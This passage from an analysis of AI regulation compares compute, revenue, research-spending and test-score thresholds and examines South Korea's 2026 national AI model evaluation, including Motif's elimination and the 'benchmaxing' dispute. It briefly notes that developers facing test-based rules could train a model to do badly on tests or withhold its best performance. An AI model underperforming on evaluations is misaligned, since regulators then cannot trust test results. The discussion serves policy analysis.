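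Neither is a forecast of how many models regulators will have to supervise, because both leave out models too obscure for Epoch AI's database and include models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States. Their accuracy is also hard to check, because developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they use.

A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable. The largest run is now Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and GPT-5 would barely exceed it. But developers can't know in advance how much compute their rivals are secretly using, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and periodically announce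 a new threshold.

### Revenue, research spending and tests

Annual revenue is better defined than compute, and accountants already check it. SB 53 uses it as a second condition, placing heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A startup that had raised billions and sold nothing could train the world's most capable model and still fall below the threshold.

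Research spending is closer to the purpose, because it includes the experiments and parent models that a count for one model leaves out. A threshold of $200 million for research compute would have covered Z.ai, which spent $216 million over roughly a year, but not MiniMax, which spent $141 million. But research spending is harder to define, and a company near the threshold could stay under it by classifying some of its research chips as serving customers. Spending also doesn't identify which of a company's models needs attention.

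Tested ability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and a rule based on it would cover a dangerous model even if the model was cheap to train. But developers would then want low scores, and could train a model to do badly on the test or make little effort to get its best performance. The score is also hard to define. METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, would fall on opposite sides of a 24-hour threshold.

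### Motif 3 and South Korea's second round

South Korea used a benchmark score to help decide which companies would get public support. In August 2026, four teams remained in the competition for domestic AI models, and the science ministry planned to eliminate one. Each of the other three would get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, leased for about 40 billion won, according to *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026).

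Motif Technologies, a startup that had joined late, came first among the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. It scored 47.4, against 37.4 for Upstage, 35.0 for SK Telecom and 31.0 for LG AI Research. The ministry eliminated it anyway. At first it published only the highest and average scores in each category, but it released the rest on 27 August after Motif objected. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results, with the maximum points in brackets here:

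| Team | Index (25) | State benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Startup heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

The ten experts judged written submissions and questioned the teams about strategy, achievements and benefits to the country. The 49 startup heads and 185 members of the public tried each team's website and rated it from 1 to 5. The startup heads gave Motif an average of 2.8 and SK Telecom 3.9. These ratings partly reflected the product rather than the model. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif also asked whether the testers knew who had made each product, since a famous name might have influenced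 them.

The ministry defended itself by saying that it had agreed on the criteria with all four teams and announced the final plan beforehand, and that nobody had objected. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, adds that the ministry adopted the index for this round because of its international credibility. The ministry praised Motif 3 as the best model on the index from outside the United States and China, but wanted models that people would find useful.

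That is a legitimate aim, but the result also depended on a formula. The ministry divided each index score by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4 points. No model was anywhere near 100 on this index. Even GPT-6 Astra got 61 in September, the same as its predecessor, as 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reported. Suppose the ministry had instead given the best entrant all 25 points and the others a proportional share. LG would have received

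$$25 \times \frac{31.0}{47.4} \approx 16.4$$

and finished with 77.6 points in total. Motif would have had 78.9, and the other two just over 80, so the ministry would have eliminated LG. Neither formula is obviously right, but a choice between them can matter as much as the models' performance.

### Did Motif tune its model to the test?

Rivals suspected Motif of "benchmaxing", or designing training to raise particular benchmark scores rather than general ability. AfterQuery, an American seller of training data, had announced on LinkedIn that it was Motif 3's "sole data partner". It highlighted results on several benchmarks, two of which were in the index at the time, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*. Motif's chief executive replied that AfterQuery sells many kinds of agent tasks and that the scores rose because the model had become a better agent.

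The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. But an industry source pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only the model's replies, which can't show how a company trained it (quoted in 서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*).

Motif's high index score and low user ratings are consistent with tuning, but also with a good agent that has a poor website. Training a model on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark is different from having it memorize the answers, and may well make it more useful. Motif could have helped its case by publishing scores from before and after it used AfterQuery's data, as rivals had asked it to.

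The agency running the program dismissed Motif's objection on 10 September without giving reasons, according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026). Artificial Analysis had revised the index earlier that month. The company's co-founder said the revision had nothing to do with Motif, as 장 reports in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관* (2026). A government that relies on a private index should therefore specify which version it uses, or the company that owns the index can accidentally change the government's rule.

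### Public figures, confidential reports or official tests

The Korean companies disagreed about how much weight public benchmarks should have. One of the three that advanced told 서 that the weight should fall because even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular tests. In 장, 김 and 이 (2026), *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, an employee of a participating company reasonably countered that cutting the benchmarks' share would give more weight to the experts. Nobody outside knew how the ministry had chosen those experts or exactly what they had rewarded, while public scores at least let outsiders redo the arithmetic.

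Confidential reporting suits figures that developers won't publish, such as training compute. Under the European approach, developers give officials a number and a method that can be compared with internal records, without revealing either to competitors. The value of this approach depends on whether officials make that comparison. If they don't, they are relying on the developer's word, as the public does, although the developer can be fined for misleading them. Because the reports are confidential, the public also can't check whether a regulator has missed a model that should be covered.

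Officials who commission their own tests can choose which abilities to measure and keep the questions secret. But it is hard to write a test that separates good models from slightly better ones. South Korea's own benchmark covered eight areas, including mathematics, Korean and safety, yet the four teams finished within 0.7 points of each other, so the benchmark had almost no effect on who advanced.

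Laws about dangerous models work better with both confidential compute reports and official tests than with either alone. Officials can use the reports to decide which models to prepare for, then use the tests to correct errors made by relying on a compute threshold. In a competition like South Korea's, the ministry could commission new agent tasks after the teams have submitted their final models. If Motif 3 had kept its lead on tasks that neither Motif nor AfterQuery had seen, it would have been much harder to suspect Motif of benchmaxing.
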